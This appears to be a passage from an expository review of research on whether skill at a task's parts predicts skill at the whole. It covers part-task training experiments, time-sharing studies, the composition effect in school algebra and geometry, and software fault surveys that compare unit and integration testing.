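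*The Training of Complex Task Performance* (Fabiani, Buckley and colleagues, 1989) compared the two methods with ordinary play in an experiment with 33 people. The group trained with Frederiksen and White's exercises scored highest, the emphasis-change group came second, and the group that had simply played the game came last. When everyone then played while doing other tasks, the emphasis-change group's performance suffered least. Each group had only about 11 members, but the results are a reason not to treat "performance on the whole" as a single quantity, since the highest-scoring group was not the one whose skill held up best when conditions changed.

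Roessingh and colleagues later gave twelve students 16 hours each on Space Fortress. Six played the full game throughout. The others began with a simpler version that had no mines and no missile shortage, and switched to the full game after about 100, 200 or 600 minutes. Part practice generally appeared to help, especially for those who switched after 100 or 200 minutes. Roessingh and colleagues calculated that the ideal was to spend 47 percent of the time on the simpler version. That figure deserves little weight because they assumed that the benefit grows in proportion to the hours of part practice, and because the estimate is based on six people, two for each switching time.

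Emphasis change has since worked fairly well outside the game. *Identifying training modalities to improve multitasking in older adults* (2014) found, as several earlier studies had, that varying the priority of two tasks improved people's ability to coordinate them more than keeping the priorities fixed. Two other studies had found no difference. The paper suggests this is because they mainly tested performance with equal priority on both tasks, which both kinds of training improve.

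### The 2013 meta-analysis

By 2013 the literature contained so many conflicting results that one more experiment could not settle much. *Effectiveness of Part-Task Training and Increasing-Difficulty Training Strategies* (Wickens, Hutchins, Carolan and Cumming, 2013) combined 37 transfer studies. Twenty-two of these dealt with part training, and they yielded 65 comparisons between part-task and whole-task groups. The tasks included tracking, simulated driving, Morse code, poetry and preparing a legal presentation. *Understanding the Impact of Training on Performance*, an Army report by Plott, McDermott and colleagues (2014), including Wickens, gives the detailed figures.

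Wickens and colleagues used two measures. The *transfer ratio* is the part-task group's score on the whole task divided by the whole-task group's score. If the part-task group destroys 8 fortresses and the whole-task group destroys 10, the ratio is 0.8, meaning that part practice did 20 percent worse. (This differs from Katona's percentage, which subtracts the starting score first. In Goettl and Shute's trial, 58 percent transfer corresponds to a ratio of 10.1 / 14.1, or 0.72.)

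*Hedges' g* compares the difference between the groups with the spread of scores within them:

*g* = (mean of part-task group − mean of whole-task group) / pooled standard deviation

with a small correction for the size of the sample. If people within each group typically differ from their group's average by 4 fortresses, a deficit of 2 fortresses gives a *g* of about −0.5. Zero means no difference on this measure, as 1 does on the transfer ratio.

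| Comparison with whole-task practice | Transfer ratio | Hedges' *g* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Part training, all contrasts | 0.87 | −0.06 |
| Parts that people do at the same time in the whole | 0.71 | −0.35 |
| Parts that people do in sequence in the whole | no clear difference | no clear difference |
| Part training, more difficult tasks | 0.83 | −0.10 |
| Part training, less difficult tasks | 0.60 | −0.49 |
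| Variable-priority training (against fixed priorities) | 1.27 | +0.74 |

The main finding is that practising parts separately lowers performance when the whole task requires people to do them at once. On such tasks, people who practised the parts separately scored 29 percent lower than those who practised the whole task. When the parts come one after another, the method of practice made no overall difference. Wickens and colleagues attribute the loss to time-sharing, the skill of dividing attention among several tasks, which nobody can practise on one part alone. The success of variable-priority training fits this explanation, because trainees do all the parts together throughout. For the same reason, its success supports a better way to practise the whole task rather than separate practice of the parts.

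Part training did less harm in difficult tasks. This fits the idea that attention is limited, because reducing the load helps more when a task is hard. The evidence that experienced trainees lose more from part practice is mixed. Their *g* was −0.93, compared with −0.25 for novices, but the transfer ratio was 0.84 for both groups.

An instructor's presence also seemed to matter. Part training did worse than whole-task training when an instructor was in the room (a ratio of 0.85) and better when there was none (1.11). An instructor may give beginners the same help that dividing the task does, for example by telling them what to attend to first.

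The meta-analysis treated simplification separately, as one of several ways of gradually increasing difficulty. On average, these methods neither significantly improved nor significantly worsened later performance. Raising the difficulty on a fixed schedule made later performance 23 percent worse, while adjusting the difficulty to each trainee's progress substantially improved it.

The direction of the main finding is more secure than its size. The overall transfer ratio implies a deficit of 13 percent, while a *g* of −0.06 is close to no difference. The two can disagree partly because *g* was available for only 35 of the 65 contrasts. The analysis also treated each contrast as independent, although the average study supplied about three, so one unusual experiment with many comparisons could strongly influence the result. In addition, the experimenters did not assign tasks to be simultaneous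 or sequential. Simultaneous tasks in this literature tend to involve steering or tracking, and they may differ from Morse code and poetry in other ways that matter.

An average over many studies also combines results from well-chosen and badly chosen parts. Goettl and Shute showed how much the choice of parts can change the result.

### Finding the parts that matter

After their slalom trial, Goettl and Shute reversed the design. On the third day they gave the component tasks to the people who had practised only the slalom, to see which components they had improved at without practising them. They call this improvement *backward transfer*. If flying the slalom makes someone better at a component, the slalom presumably uses that skill.

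Practising the slalom helped much with only two of the five groups of components. People who had practised it scored 88 percent at flying through single gates, compared with 69 percent for the part-task group when it first trained on them. They were also better at rolling the plane to a given angle. They were hardly better at finding gates on the map, and no better at levelling the plane or changing its heading. The part-task group had apparently spent much of its day on skills that people did not learn or need in the slalom.

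In a second experiment with 132 new people, Goettl and Shute compared three kinds of practice. One group flew the slalom, another practised mainly single gates, and the third practised altitude, heading and map reading. The slalom group was ahead at the start of the test. By the second block of trials, the single-gate group had caught up with the slalom group and was significantly more accurate than the altitude-and-heading group. The single-gate group's transfer in that block was 112 percent for speed and 122 percent for accuracy.

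Transfer on the same task thus rose from 58 percent to over 100 percent when the researchers chose better parts. But the improvement was in accuracy on the easier courses. The differences in speed were not significant, and the groups did not differ on the harder courses. The advantage over the altitude-and-heading group also shrank as everyone kept flying the slalom, since each test flight was also practice. Flying through single gates is a segment of the slalom, whereas most of the discarded tasks were fractions of it, so the experiment can't show whether the parts worked because they were relevant or because they were segments.

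Researchers using a flight simulator had carefully divided the slalom into 19 components, but most turned out to contribute little. The researchers discovered this only by having people do the whole task.

### Excavators and robots

Two later experiments favoured part training more than the meta-analysis would suggest. In a study by So, Proctor and colleagues (2013), people who learned to operate a simulated hydraulic excavator by practising the parts retained the skill better than those who practised the whole task. Most experiments test people soon after training and would miss such a difference. Hillman's *Part-Task Training versus Whole-Task Training for Simple versus Complex Tasks* (2020) still described retention as a neglected measure.

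In the other experiment, reported in *Transferring from the Simulator to a Live Robotic Environment*, McDermott, Carolan and colleagues (2013) wanted to study parts of a task that people do at the same time but that are otherwise separate. Their 39 volunteers had to drive a small robot vehicle by remote control through a model city, spot model tanks and trucks, and identify each as friendly, enemy or neutral. Steering does not alter what a tank looks like, so driving and identifying compete only for the operator's attention.

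All participants trained first on a simulator. A week later they drove the real vehicle, repeating the run until they finished it within the time limit without mistakes or ran out of attempts. Before this test, one group got extra practice on parts of the task, including driving the real vehicle.

| Practice in the simulator | Extra practice before the live test | Average collisions, first live run | Average runs needed to pass |
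| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parts | Parts | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Parts | None | 9.1 | 4.1 |
| Parts, then whole | None | 4.0 | 5.3 |
| Whole | None | 4.6 | 3.4 |

The last column covers only the 29 people who passed. (McDermott and colleagues' text gives 5.92 for the third group in place of 5.29, but the average for all 29 people comes out right only with 5.29.)

The group with extra part practice did best. It also spent 46 percent less time on the real vehicle than the others, which matters to an army with few robots and many trainees. McDermott and colleagues argue that extra time alone does not explain the result, because the group improved at driving but not at spotting or identifying vehicles. But the extra driving practice was on the real vehicle, which had a pistol-grip controller that the simulator lacked, while the spotting and identifying exercises were still done on a computer. Getting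 used to the new controller could account for much of the benefit.

The fairest comparison of part-task and whole-task practice is between the second and fourth rows, because neither group had used the real vehicle. The whole-task group had half as many collisions and needed slightly fewer runs, but with nine or ten people in each group and very uneven scores, neither difference was significant. The experiment is good evidence that a little practice with the actual equipment helps, even on one part at a time. It does not overturn the finding that people lose something by practising simultaneous parts separately.

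### Why the value of practice is not a forecast

Although there are many of these experiments, they are of limited help in predicting whole-task performance from part scores, because they compare two ways of using practice time. The transfer ratio is 1 whether both groups complete the whole task 5 percent of the time or both complete it 95 percent of the time. A ratio of 0.71 is a reason to choose whole-task practice, but it does not mean that people complete the whole task 29 percent less often than their part scores predict. Showing that would require measuring the composition gap.

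Goettl and Shute's second experiment comes close to this. The single-gate group averaged 81 percent on its practice tasks, then got through 58 percent of the gates in the first block of slalom flights on the easier courses and 73 percent in the next block. But the practice gates came in various sizes and at various speeds and angles, and the group's practice also included a pitching exercise. Nobody can tell how much of the drop was a composition gap, caused by having to fly through gates one after another, and how much came from the slalom's gates being harder.

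A part can also be worth testing even if practising it doesn't improve the whole. In the first experiment, people with good spatial ability did better both at the slalom and at finding gates on the map, so a tester could have used the map task to help identify people likely to be good pilots. Yet a day of flying the slalom barely improved anyone's map reading. Goettl and Shute suggest that either the slalom doesn't depend on map-reading skill, or it does but the skill is a fairly fixed ability that this kind of practice can't change. In the second case, the part that best predicted performance could look useless in a training experiment.

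People who are about equally good at the parts can still differ on the whole task. Salthouse and Prill (1983) trained people to judge where moving objects' paths would cross, then compared how well the best and worst performers made the component judgements. The two groups had similar component skills, but the good performers seemed to run through the sequence of judgements repeatedly, while the poor ones went through it once. As in Cheung's model of software, the result depended on how many times each part ran, and the two groups would have scored about the same on a test of the parts.

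## Prediction studies: do part scores forecast the whole

Training experiments compare ways of using practice time, but finding out whether part scores forecast the whole requires testing the same people on both. Several studies did this with laboratory tracking, in which a person works a control to keep a pointer on target, and others used school mathematics. Some predicted a group's average and others predicted which individuals would do well, so results that look contradictory sometimes concern different questions.

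### Multiplying time on target

A common score in tracking is time on target, the share of a trial during which the pointer is on the target. The product rule applies directly to this score. If performance on two controls is independent, someone who is on target 70 percent of the time with one and 60 percent with the other should be on target with both at once 42 percent of the time.

Multiplying a group's averages can give too low a figure even if the rule holds for each person, just as a mixture of easy and hard runs can. Suppose half the people are on target 80 percent of the time with each control, and the other half 40 percent. The group averages 60 percent on each control, so multiplying the averages predicts 36 percent for both together. But under the same rule, the better half would score 64 percent and the worse half 16 percent, which averages 40 percent. A researcher can avoid this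 four-point error by multiplying each person's scores before averaging.

A formula can also predict average performance correctly without helping to identify the good performers, which is what anyone selecting pilots needs to do.

### Testing components in pairs

In *The prediction of total task performance from prior practice on task components* (1965), the psychologist Edwin Fleishman tested 204 people on a harder tracking task to see whether their performance on the parts predicted their performance on the whole. Each dimension of the task had its own display and control. People practised the components singly and in combination, then did the whole task, working all the controls at once to keep the error on every display as small as possible.

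Jennings and Chiles, two researchers at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), summarise results for three single components, three pairs of components and the whole task in *An Investigation of Time-Sharing Ability as a Factor in Complex Performance* (1976). Performance on the pairs best predicted performance on the whole task, and practising two components simultaneously mattered more than which two they were.

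Pairs would be expected to predict the whole task somewhat better than single components do, since a pair covers two thirds of the task and a single component covers one third. To see whether anything more was involved, Jennings and Chiles ran a factor analysis on Fleishman's data. Factor analysis uses correlations to find groups of scores that rise and fall together from person to person, and treats each group as a sign of one underlying ability, called a factor. Two factors accounted for nearly everything the scores had in common. One involved only the single components, and the other involved only the pairs and the whole task. So people who were good at one component at a time were not necessarily good at several together.

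In a similar experiment, reported in *Studies of Component-Total Task Relations* (Freedle, Zavala and Fleishman, 1968), pairs of components were not generally better predictors than single components. The best forecast combined one particular single component with one particular pair. A researcher who compares many combinations after seeing the results will usually find one that looks good partly by chance, so that combination is a poor guide for other tasks. Jennings and Chiles re-analysed these data too, and again found one factor for single components and another for combinations.

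The parts in both experiments were all tracking tasks. North and Gopher (1976) instead had flight trainees do a tracking task and a task of reacting to digits, first separately and then together, and compared their scores with a criterion from outside the laboratory. Scores from the combined test reliably separated trainees with high potential from those with low potential, while scores from the separate tasks did not. North and Gopher attributed this to differences in how well people divide their attention.

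Their combined test was still very different from flying an aircraft, but it distinguished better trainees from worse ones. This suggests that a tester who can't run the whole task may learn a good deal by running two parts together. However, the test only ranked trainees and didn't estimate how often the better or worse ones would succeed.

### Six tasks, alone and in threes

Similarly, instructors at the FAA's academy believed that some air traffic control trainees failed because they could not do the controller's tasks at the same time, even though they had each of the separate skills. Jennings and Chiles thought the evidence for this was mostly anecdotal and designed an experiment to test the claim.

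Thirty-nine paid male college students did six tasks, in two sets of three, at an instrument panel. In one set, they pressed a button whenever a warning light changed, did mental arithmetic, and worked with the rest of their group to discover the right order for pushing some buttons. In the other, they watched four meters for a shift in a needle's average position, compared patterns of lights, and kept a moving dot at the centre of a screen. Over three days, each man did every task alone and also did the three tasks in each set simultaneously.

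The table gives the average results, along with the correlation between each man's score alone and his score on the same task under load. A correlation of 1 would mean that the score alone predicted the score under load perfectly, and 0 that it was no help. (The group problem is missing because it depended on the other people in the group.)

| Task and measure | Alone | With two other tasks | Correlation |
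| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arithmetic, seconds per problem | 10.14 | 10.89 | 0.83 |
| Arithmetic, correct answers | 70% | 58% | 0.77 |
| Patterns, correct answers | 90% | 80% | 0.66 |
| Tracking, size of error | 4.64 | 7.11 | 0.61 |
| Red lights, seconds to respond | 1.01 | 2.85 | 0.35 |
| Green lights, seconds to respond | 1.39 | 6.47 | 0.33 |
| Meters, seconds to respond | 12.53 | 23.19 | 0.17 |

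The men did worse on every task in the table when they had two others to do as well. But those who were best at arithmetic alone were mostly still the best with the other tasks added, and the same was true to a lesser degree of patterns and tracking. Tracking shows why rates and rankings need separate answers. Average error grew by half when the other tasks were added, so testing tracking alone overstated how well the men would perform, but it was still a fair guide to who would track well.

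For the three monitoring measures, scores on the test alone were poor predictors of scores under load. With 39 men, the correlation for the meters is indistinguishable from zero. Noisy measurement could produce such low correlations, because a score that changes at random between sessions can't predict anything. But noise is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since each monitoring measure was significantly consistent between sessions, both alone and under load.

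When the men did each task alone, their speed on the green lights had almost no correlation with their speed on the meters (−0.06). Under load the correlation was 0.61, even though the lights and the meters belonged to different sets and nobody watched both at once. The factor analysis put the lights alone on one factor, the meters alone on a second, and both under load on a third. Jennings and Chiles interpreted the third factor as a time-sharing ability, which they had defined beforehand as one that differs reliably between people, affects complex performance, and is independent of how well someone does the component tasks alone.

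Jennings and Chiles suggest that such an ability, if it exists, showed up only in monitoring because people set priorities. Arithmetic needs constant involvement, so the men put it first and glanced at the lights when they could. Arithmetic under load was therefore still mainly a test of arithmetic, while the lights became a test of how readily a man could move his attention away from his sums. This fits an earlier experiment by the same researchers, in which people with blood alcohol levels of around 0.1 percent got worse at tracking and monitoring but not at arithmetic.

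There was no sign of a general talent for doing several things at once, which would have raised scores on all the tasks under load. This is evidence against a broad version of the instructors' belief, but a narrower version could still be true, in which the weak trainees neglect whatever seems less urgent.

The factor analysis tends to hide that the best predictor of how fast a man responded to the green lights under load was how fast he compared patterns alone, with a correlation of 0.65. That is twice as high as for the lights' own test, although the pattern task was in a different set. Speed at arithmetic alone did about as well as the lights' own test (0.35). The largest of eleven correlations in a small sample tends to be too large, so these figures deserve caution. But they suggest that the part scores held more information about monitoring under load than the matching part test did,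 perhaps because men who finished the demanding work quickly had more time to look up. Jennings and Chiles rejected that explanation because the active tasks and the monitoring fell on independent factors. With 22 scores from 39 men spread over seven factors, the analysis is too weak to settle the matter, and they wanted a replication themselves.

### The composition effect in algebra

Competition for attention can't explain a failure to combine parts that are done one after another. In the training experiments, people who practised such parts separately did about as well as people who practised the whole. One might therefore expect part scores to predict performance on the whole well for a written problem with two short steps.

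In *The Composition Effect in Symbolizing*, Heffernan and Koedinger (1997) tested this with 79 ninth-grade pupils near Pittsburgh who were in the first month of a low-level algebra course. In one problem, Ann is in a rowboat 800 yards from the dock, on a lake 2,400 yards wide. She rows towards the dock for *m* minutes at 40 yards per minute, and the pupil has to write an expression for her distance from the dock. Only 13 percent of the pupils gave the correct answer, 800 − 40*m*.

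The same problem divides into two easier ones:

- Ann is 800 yards from the dock and rows *y* yards towards it. How far away is she now? (800 − *y*)
- Ann rows for *m* minutes at 40 yards per minute. How far has she rowed? (40*m*)

Earlier researchers had noticed that some pupils fail multi-step problems even though they can do each step. This might be only because two steps give two chances to go wrong. Heffernan and Koedinger ruled this out by marking a problem split in two as correct only if the pupil got both halves right.

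They varied three other features at the same time. Some versions left out the irrelevant number, such as the width of the lake in Ann's story. Some added hints that restated the story almost as equations and named the operation to use. Some replaced the letter with an ordinary number, so the pupil had to write 800 − 40 × 11. Each of the eight stories had sixteen versions, making 128 problems.

| Change to the problem | Improvement in correct answers |
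| --- | --- |
| Split it into two questions | 22 points |
| Leave out the irrelevant number | 11.8 points |
| Replace the letter with a number | 4.5 points (not significant) |
| Add hints | 3.1 points (not significant) |

Heffernan and Koedinger measured the 22-point shortfall against how often pupils actually got both halves right, rather than against the product of the two halves' success rates. This is a demanding standard, and it already allows for any tendency for the same pupils to succeed on both halves.

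### A missing skill or more ways to guess wrong

Heffernan and Koedinger considered two explanations. The first is that pupils lack a skill that neither half of the problem requires. A beginner may know how to subtract a number or a letter from 800 without knowing that an expression such as 40*m* can go in the same place. This gap may explain one pupil's answer to another of their problems. Sue has 72 dollars, spends *m* dollars on her mother and divides the rest equally among four sisters, so each sister gets (72 − *m*)/4. The pupil wrote "72-m = n/4=". The pupil evidently knew both steps and their order, but had to invent a new letter for the result of the first.

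The second explanation is that pupils guess, and a longer expression offers more ways to guess wrong. Heffernan and Koedinger worked out the odds for a pupil who knows which numbers and operations appear but arranges them at random. The whole problem without the irrelevant number has three quantities and two operations. The chance of putting the right quantity first is 1/3, the chance of choosing the right operation next is 1/2, and the chance of then choosing the right quantity is 1/2. The rest is determined, so the guess succeeds with probability

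1/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/12

Each half has only two quantities to put in order, so a pupil who guesses gets both halves right with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. If pupils guess, the whole will therefore be harder than either half.

But if each half also contains an irrelevant number, a guessing pupil has to pick the first quantity from three and the second from the remaining two, which gives a 1/6 chance of getting each half right and a 1/36 chance of getting both. Guessers should then find the split problem with an irrelevant number harder than the whole problem without one. The pupils found it significantly easier. Heffernan and Koedinger tried other assumptions about how pupils guess, and all of them wrongly predicted that the irrelevant number would matter more than splitting the problem.

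This is good evidence that guessing alone does not explain the effect. Still, pupils did worse when problems included irrelevant numbers, which suggests that many were guessing. The results with hints also support the missing-skill explanation. Hints raised scores by about 7 points on the split problems and by almost nothing on the whole ones, as one would expect if pupils understood the story but could not write the answer down.

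### The follow-up

If pupils lack a skill of combining symbols, combining steps should give them no special trouble in arithmetic, where they can calculate 72 − 32 = 40 and use the 40 in the next step. Heffernan and Koedinger (1998) tested this prediction on 74 pupils at an urban school in *A Developmental Model for Algebra Symbolization*. It failed for the group as a whole, because combining steps added about as much difficulty in arithmetic as in algebra.

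The pattern Heffernan and Koedinger expected did appear in the better half of the class. The weakest pupils could write hardly any algebraic expressions, so their scores could not drop much further on the combined ones. This explanation is reasonable, but the researchers came to it after seeing the results, so it is weaker support than a successful prediction would have been.

Forty-three pupils solved at least one two-step arithmetic problem and at least one split algebra problem. Seventeen of them, or 40 percent, solved no two-step algebra problem. These 17 may have had all the parts without being able to do the whole, but each pupil met only two problems of each kind. A pupil with a 40 percent chance of solving a two-step algebra problem would fail both 36 percent of the time (0.6 × 0.6), so a result like this could arise even if none of the 17 lacked the skill entirely. About a third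 of their errors were of the expected kind, such as stopping after the first step.

Heffernan and Koedinger got better evidence from a training study. They spent an hour teaching 39 pupils to combine expressions, such as turning X = 72 − *m* and B = X/4 into B = (72 − *m*)/4. The exercises contained no stories, yet the pupils became significantly better at algebra word problems. The researchers' brief report mentions no comparison group, so some of the improvement may have come from taking a similar test twice. Still, it is hard to see why these exercises would help pupils who had trouble reading the stories in word problems.

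On this account, the algebra problem had three parts, and the split version tested only two. It left out combining the expressions, which is a separate step, like the glue logic that joins software components. A tester who had included that step would probably have predicted performance on the whole problem much better. The training result also suggests that such a gap may not last, because someone who can already do the other parts may need only an hour to learn the missing one.

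### When the whole is easier than its parts

Koedinger later looked for the same effect in geometry with Roll and Kao, and found the reverse. *The Composition Effect* describes a 2006 study of problems in which pupils find a shaded area by calculating the areas of an outer and an inner shape and subtracting. Pupils also answered each of the three steps as a separate question. On a test they took after learning the single steps but before practising whole problems, 48 percent solved the whole problem, and only 33 percent got all three separate questions right.

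Of the 66 pupils in this comparison, 32 solved the whole problem and 22 passed every part. At least ten pupils therefore solved the whole problem after failing a test of one of its steps. An examiner who assumed that failing a necessary step rules out solving the whole problem would have been wrong about these pupils.

Roll and colleagues had predicted a gap in this direction. A pupil has to make sense of a cluttered diagram to find any one area. Pupils do this once when they solve the whole problem but more than once when they answer separate questions, so the same difficulty can lower several part scores. The evidence for this explanation is only partial. Pupils did not do significantly worse on the outer shape in the cluttered diagram than on an equivalent shape drawn alone, and the gap was no longer significant after they had practised whole problems. Each pupil also had only one attempt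 at each question, so a careless slip would count as failing a part.

### How poor a predictor is part competence

Part competence was still a useful predictor of whole performance. In the geometry study, a statistical model that used each pupil's part scores and the shape in the diagram correctly classified 76 percent of pupils as solving or failing the whole problem. Always guessing the more common result would have been right 52 percent of the time. The model was fitted to the same pupils it classified, which tends to raise its accuracy. Pupils who could do the subtraction step had about nine times the odds of solving the whole problem as pupils who could not. Scores on arithmetic done alone predicted scores on arithmetic under load even better.

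The claim is true in narrower circumstances. One is when the whole task requires something that no part test includes, such as substituting one expression into another. Another is when doing the parts together changes how people do one of them, as when the men at the instrument panel delayed responding to the warning lights. The part that suffers is then likely to be the one people consider least important, and its separate test will be the least informative about performance on the whole task. A tester who knows what people neglect under pressure can therefore make a reasonable guess about which part scores to distrust.

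These studies are less useful for predicting performance on long tasks. The algebra problems had two steps, the geometry problems had three, and nobody at the instrument panel did more than three things at once. Whether the results extend to longer tasks depends on why people who can do the steps separately fail to join them. Suppose that 60 percent of the people who can do two steps separately can also join them. A two-step test can't show whether joining is a skill that a person either has or lacks, or whether each join has an independent 60 percent chance of success. If it is a skill, the same 60 percent of people will complete a ten-step task. If each join is a matter of chance, only about 1 percent will, because the task has nine joins.

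## Fault surveys: what tests of the parts miss

Psychologists had to run experiments to learn what goes wrong between the parts of a task. Software companies collect similar evidence as they work, because testers log the defects they find and programmers record how they fixed them. A *fault survey* uses these records to show what kinds of defects a project produced and which tests caught them.

The researcher takes the fault reports from one release or period, removes duplicates and false alarms, and sorts each remaining fault into a category by reading the corrected code or asking the programmer who fixed it. If the log records the stage at which each fault was found, the researcher can also count how many were found in tests of isolated parts, in tests of the complete system and in use by customers. If tests of the parts were enough, almost no faults would turn up in the later stages.

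A *fault* here is a mistake in the code, and a *failure* is wrong behaviour that someone notices. One fault can cause many failures, and some faults remain in a program for years without causing any.

### How two correct units share a fault

*Benchmarking Component and Integration Testing in Microservices*, by Gregor, Skalski and Pretschner, gives a simple example of an interface fault, in which one service sends a user's ID as a whole number while another expects a string of characters. For example, a shop's order service might send the number 42 when its refund service expects the text "42", which a computer treats as a different value.

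| Test | What happens | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Orders, with a stand-in for Refunds | Orders sends 42, and the stand-in accepts it | Pass |
| Refunds, with input from the tester | Refunds receives "42" and finds the customer | Pass |
| Orders and Refunds together | Orders sends 42, and Refunds finds no such customer | Fail |

More unit tests of the same kind would not help, because the programmer who wrote Orders also wrote the stand-in for Refunds and based both on the same belief about what Refunds accepts.

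### What large projects recorded

Perry and Stieg (1992), in *Software Faults in Evolving a Large, Real-Time System*, surveyed one release of an AT&T system with at least a million lines of code. Fault logging began after programmers had reviewed the code and run unit tests. Testers then tested isolated portions of the system, followed by the entire system in a laboratory. The whole-system tests found the most faults, whether the faults came from the requirements, the design or the coding. Perry and Stieg point out that testers were also looking hardest at this stage, so the counts partly reflect effort.

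They then asked the programmers responsible for the design and coding faults to assign each one to one of 22 types. By their count, 49 percent were interface faults, which involve something that a module uses but that lies outside it. These were about as hard to find as the others but took 56 percent of the effort spent fixing faults.

Perry and Stieg defined interface faults broadly. They treated six fault types as internal to a module and counted all the rest as interface faults, including mistakes in error handling, resource allocation and data structures. Without those three groups, the share of interface faults would be about 41 percent. Earlier surveys they cite put the share at 39 percent in a medium-sized system and 68 percent in a large one.

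Their figures on causes help explain why unit tests miss these faults. Of the faults that arose from incomplete requirements, 80 percent were interface faults, compared with 45 percent of those that arose from ambiguous requirements. A programmer who isn't told what a neighbouring module needs can't write code or tests for that need.

The survey has weaknesses. About a third of the questionnaires were not returned, and some programmers answered up to nine months after the repair. The company allowed no checks on the answers and kept the number of faults secret.

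*Integration Testing* (Anderson, 2011), a set of university lectures, summarises a similar finding by Robyn Lutz about software on the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. Lutz traced documented software errors back to the human errors and flaws in procedure behind them, and concluded that interface failures contributed significantly to the number of faults.

Eldh, Punnekkat and colleagues (2007), in *Component Testing Is Not Enough*, examined the corrected code itself, so they depended less on programmers' memories. They studied part of a telecommunications system at Ericsson, for which testers and customers had filed 4,769 failure reports. They selected 362 that had led to corrections and were easy to trace through a label in the code. Many were duplicates or problems with how engineers had assembled the system, which left 204 software faults.

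The largest group, 38 percent, was missing code. Another 8 percent was surplus code that the programmer had to remove. Simple slips in using the programming language, the sort that automatic checkers look for, made up only 4 percent.

Missing and surplus code together account for 47 percent of the faults in Eldh and colleagues' data, although they describe this as the majority. They also say that such faults first appear at integration or system level, but they inferred the level from the type of fault without counting which tests had found each one.

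The inference is reasonable for missing code, because a tester can execute every line of a component without noticing that it lacks a line for handling a message from another component. Eldh and colleagues also argue that component tests could not have found the 34 percent of faults whose repair involved more than one file. This argument is less convincing, because the component had nearly 200,000 lines of code and the files may well have belonged together.

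Their own history of the project shows that testing the parts was worthwhile. In 2005 the team improved its component tests, and quality rose greatly. Most failure reports then came from within the organisation, whereas most had previously come from customers and other outsiders.

### Faults that never reach the log

Programmers in both companies fixed many of their own mistakes without reporting them. The logs therefore leave out much of what unit tests caught, which makes unit tests look worse than they are.

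Suppose programmers make 1,000 mistakes, 800 inside units and 200 in the interfaces between them. Unit tests catch 600 of the mistakes inside units and none of the interface mistakes, and the programmers fix those 600 without logging them. The log then contains 400 faults, half of them interface faults, although interface faults were only a fifth of the mistakes. Perry and Stieg's 49 percent is compatible with such a project.

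Such a figure helps a manager decide what to test next, since it describes the faults that remain after unit testing. But it is weak evidence of how often sound parts fail together, because a defect log doesn't record the parts that worked together. An assessor who reads that half of all faults lie at interfaces can't conclude that a system whose parts all pass will fail half the time, or at any other particular rate.

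### Both kinds of test on the same system

A better way to compare the two kinds of test is to run both on the same version of a system and count everything each finds. Gregor and colleagues did this in 2025 with TrainTicket, a railway booking system built for experiments. It consists of 41 *microservices*, small programs that run separately and send each other requests. Fifteen computer science students in four teams spent three months writing tests. The researchers merged these into 1,365 component tests, each covering one service alone, and 210 integration tests.

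The tests found 51 faults. Gregor and colleagues also classified each type of fault as internal to a service or as a fault of interaction, and combining the two sets of results gives this table:

| Kind of fault | Only component tests found it | Only integration tests found it | Both found it | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inside one service | 32 | 4 | 5 | 41 |
| Interaction | 4 | 6 | 0 | 10 |
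| All | 36 | 10 | 5 | 51 |

Component tests thus found 80 percent of the 51 faults, and a team that relied on them alone would have missed the other 10. In one missed fault, a service put an empty value into the address of a request, so the request did not reach its destination. In another, a service did not wait long enough for a slow neighbouring service to answer.

The integration tests found one fault per 14 tests, compared with one per 33 for the component tests. They covered only 19 services, while the component tests covered 37, so more integration tests might have found more faults.

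The kind of fault did not determine which test would find it. Component tests caught four interaction faults that no other tests caught, including one that let anybody reach an administrators' page by adding a slash to its address. A tester could find that fault by sending requests to a single service. Only integration tests caught a fault in which a service added two numbers and ignored the sum, although the mistake lay entirely inside that service.

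One of the faults classified as internal looks much like an interface fault on a smaller scale. A service checked the length of each new password only after encoding it, and the encoded version was always long enough. The check and the encoding each worked, but they ran in the wrong order. Whether this counts as a fault in a part or between parts depends on how finely the tester divides the system.

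These counts may not carry over to commercial systems. TrainTicket has no real users. It also has no official specification, so the students had to infer from the code what it was supposed to do. Before they started, they updated the software it depended on, which may have removed some faults.

Services in industrial systems can fail to work together in more ways, according to Gregor, Hentschel and colleagues (2025) in *A Taxonomy of Integration-relevant Faults for Microservice Testing*. They drew up 23 categories of fault, including refused connections and services that respond too slowly, from published research and ten interviews, then surveyed 16 other practitioners. For each of 21 categories, at least half of the 16 had experienced such a fault. The list was incomplete, since the TrainTicket study had to add a category for unauthorized access. The survey also shows the variety of faults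 better than their frequency, because a fault met once counts the same as one met every week.

### How many conditions have to coincide

If a fault appears only when parts combine in a certain way, a tester needs to know how many combinations to try. In 2004, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo examined how many conditions had to hold at once to trigger each recorded failure. They found that in several kinds of software, combinations of relatively few conditions caused the failures.

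This matters because covering all small combinations takes far fewer tests than covering all combinations. Suppose the shop's billing program from the earlier example also accepts coupons. An order can then be a gift or not, have a split bill or not, and use a coupon or not, which makes eight possible orders. Four are enough to include every pair of choices:

| Order | Gift | Split bill | Coupon |
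| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | No | No | No |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No |

Every pair of columns contains all four combinations of yes and no. The program divided by zero when a gift had a split bill, and order 4 would reveal this. These orders would miss a fault that occurred only when a gift, a split bill and a coupon were combined.

The reduction in tests grows with the number of choices. Ten yes-or-no choices allow 1,024 combinations, but six well-chosen tests cover every pair of settings and twelve cover every set of three. If no fault needs more than three conditions, those twelve tests will find every fault that all 1,024 would.

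The method requires the tester to know which conditions matter and to reduce each to a few values. It also works poorly when a failure depends on a long history of events, because every earlier event is then another condition. It is therefore better suited to checking a booking form than a task whose fortieth step depends on a choice made at the third.

### Do unit and integration tests find different faults?

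Textbooks say that unit tests find mistakes inside units and integration tests find mistakes between them. *An Analysis of the Differences between Unit and Integration Tests* (Trautsch, 2019) checked this and other supposed differences in 27 open-source projects with more than 49,000 tests.

Most of the measured differences disappeared. Integration tests took longer to run, but they also executed more code, and Trautsch found no significant difference in running time per line. Neither kind of test detected significantly more defects relative to the amount of test code, either overall or among defects in calculations, data, interfaces or program logic considered separately.

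Three differences between unit and integration tests remained. Unit tests were better at showing where a defect was, since they run less code and there are fewer places to look when one fails. Published research and programmers' comments also indicated that the two kinds of test mostly have different purposes, and that programmers find integration tests more costly.

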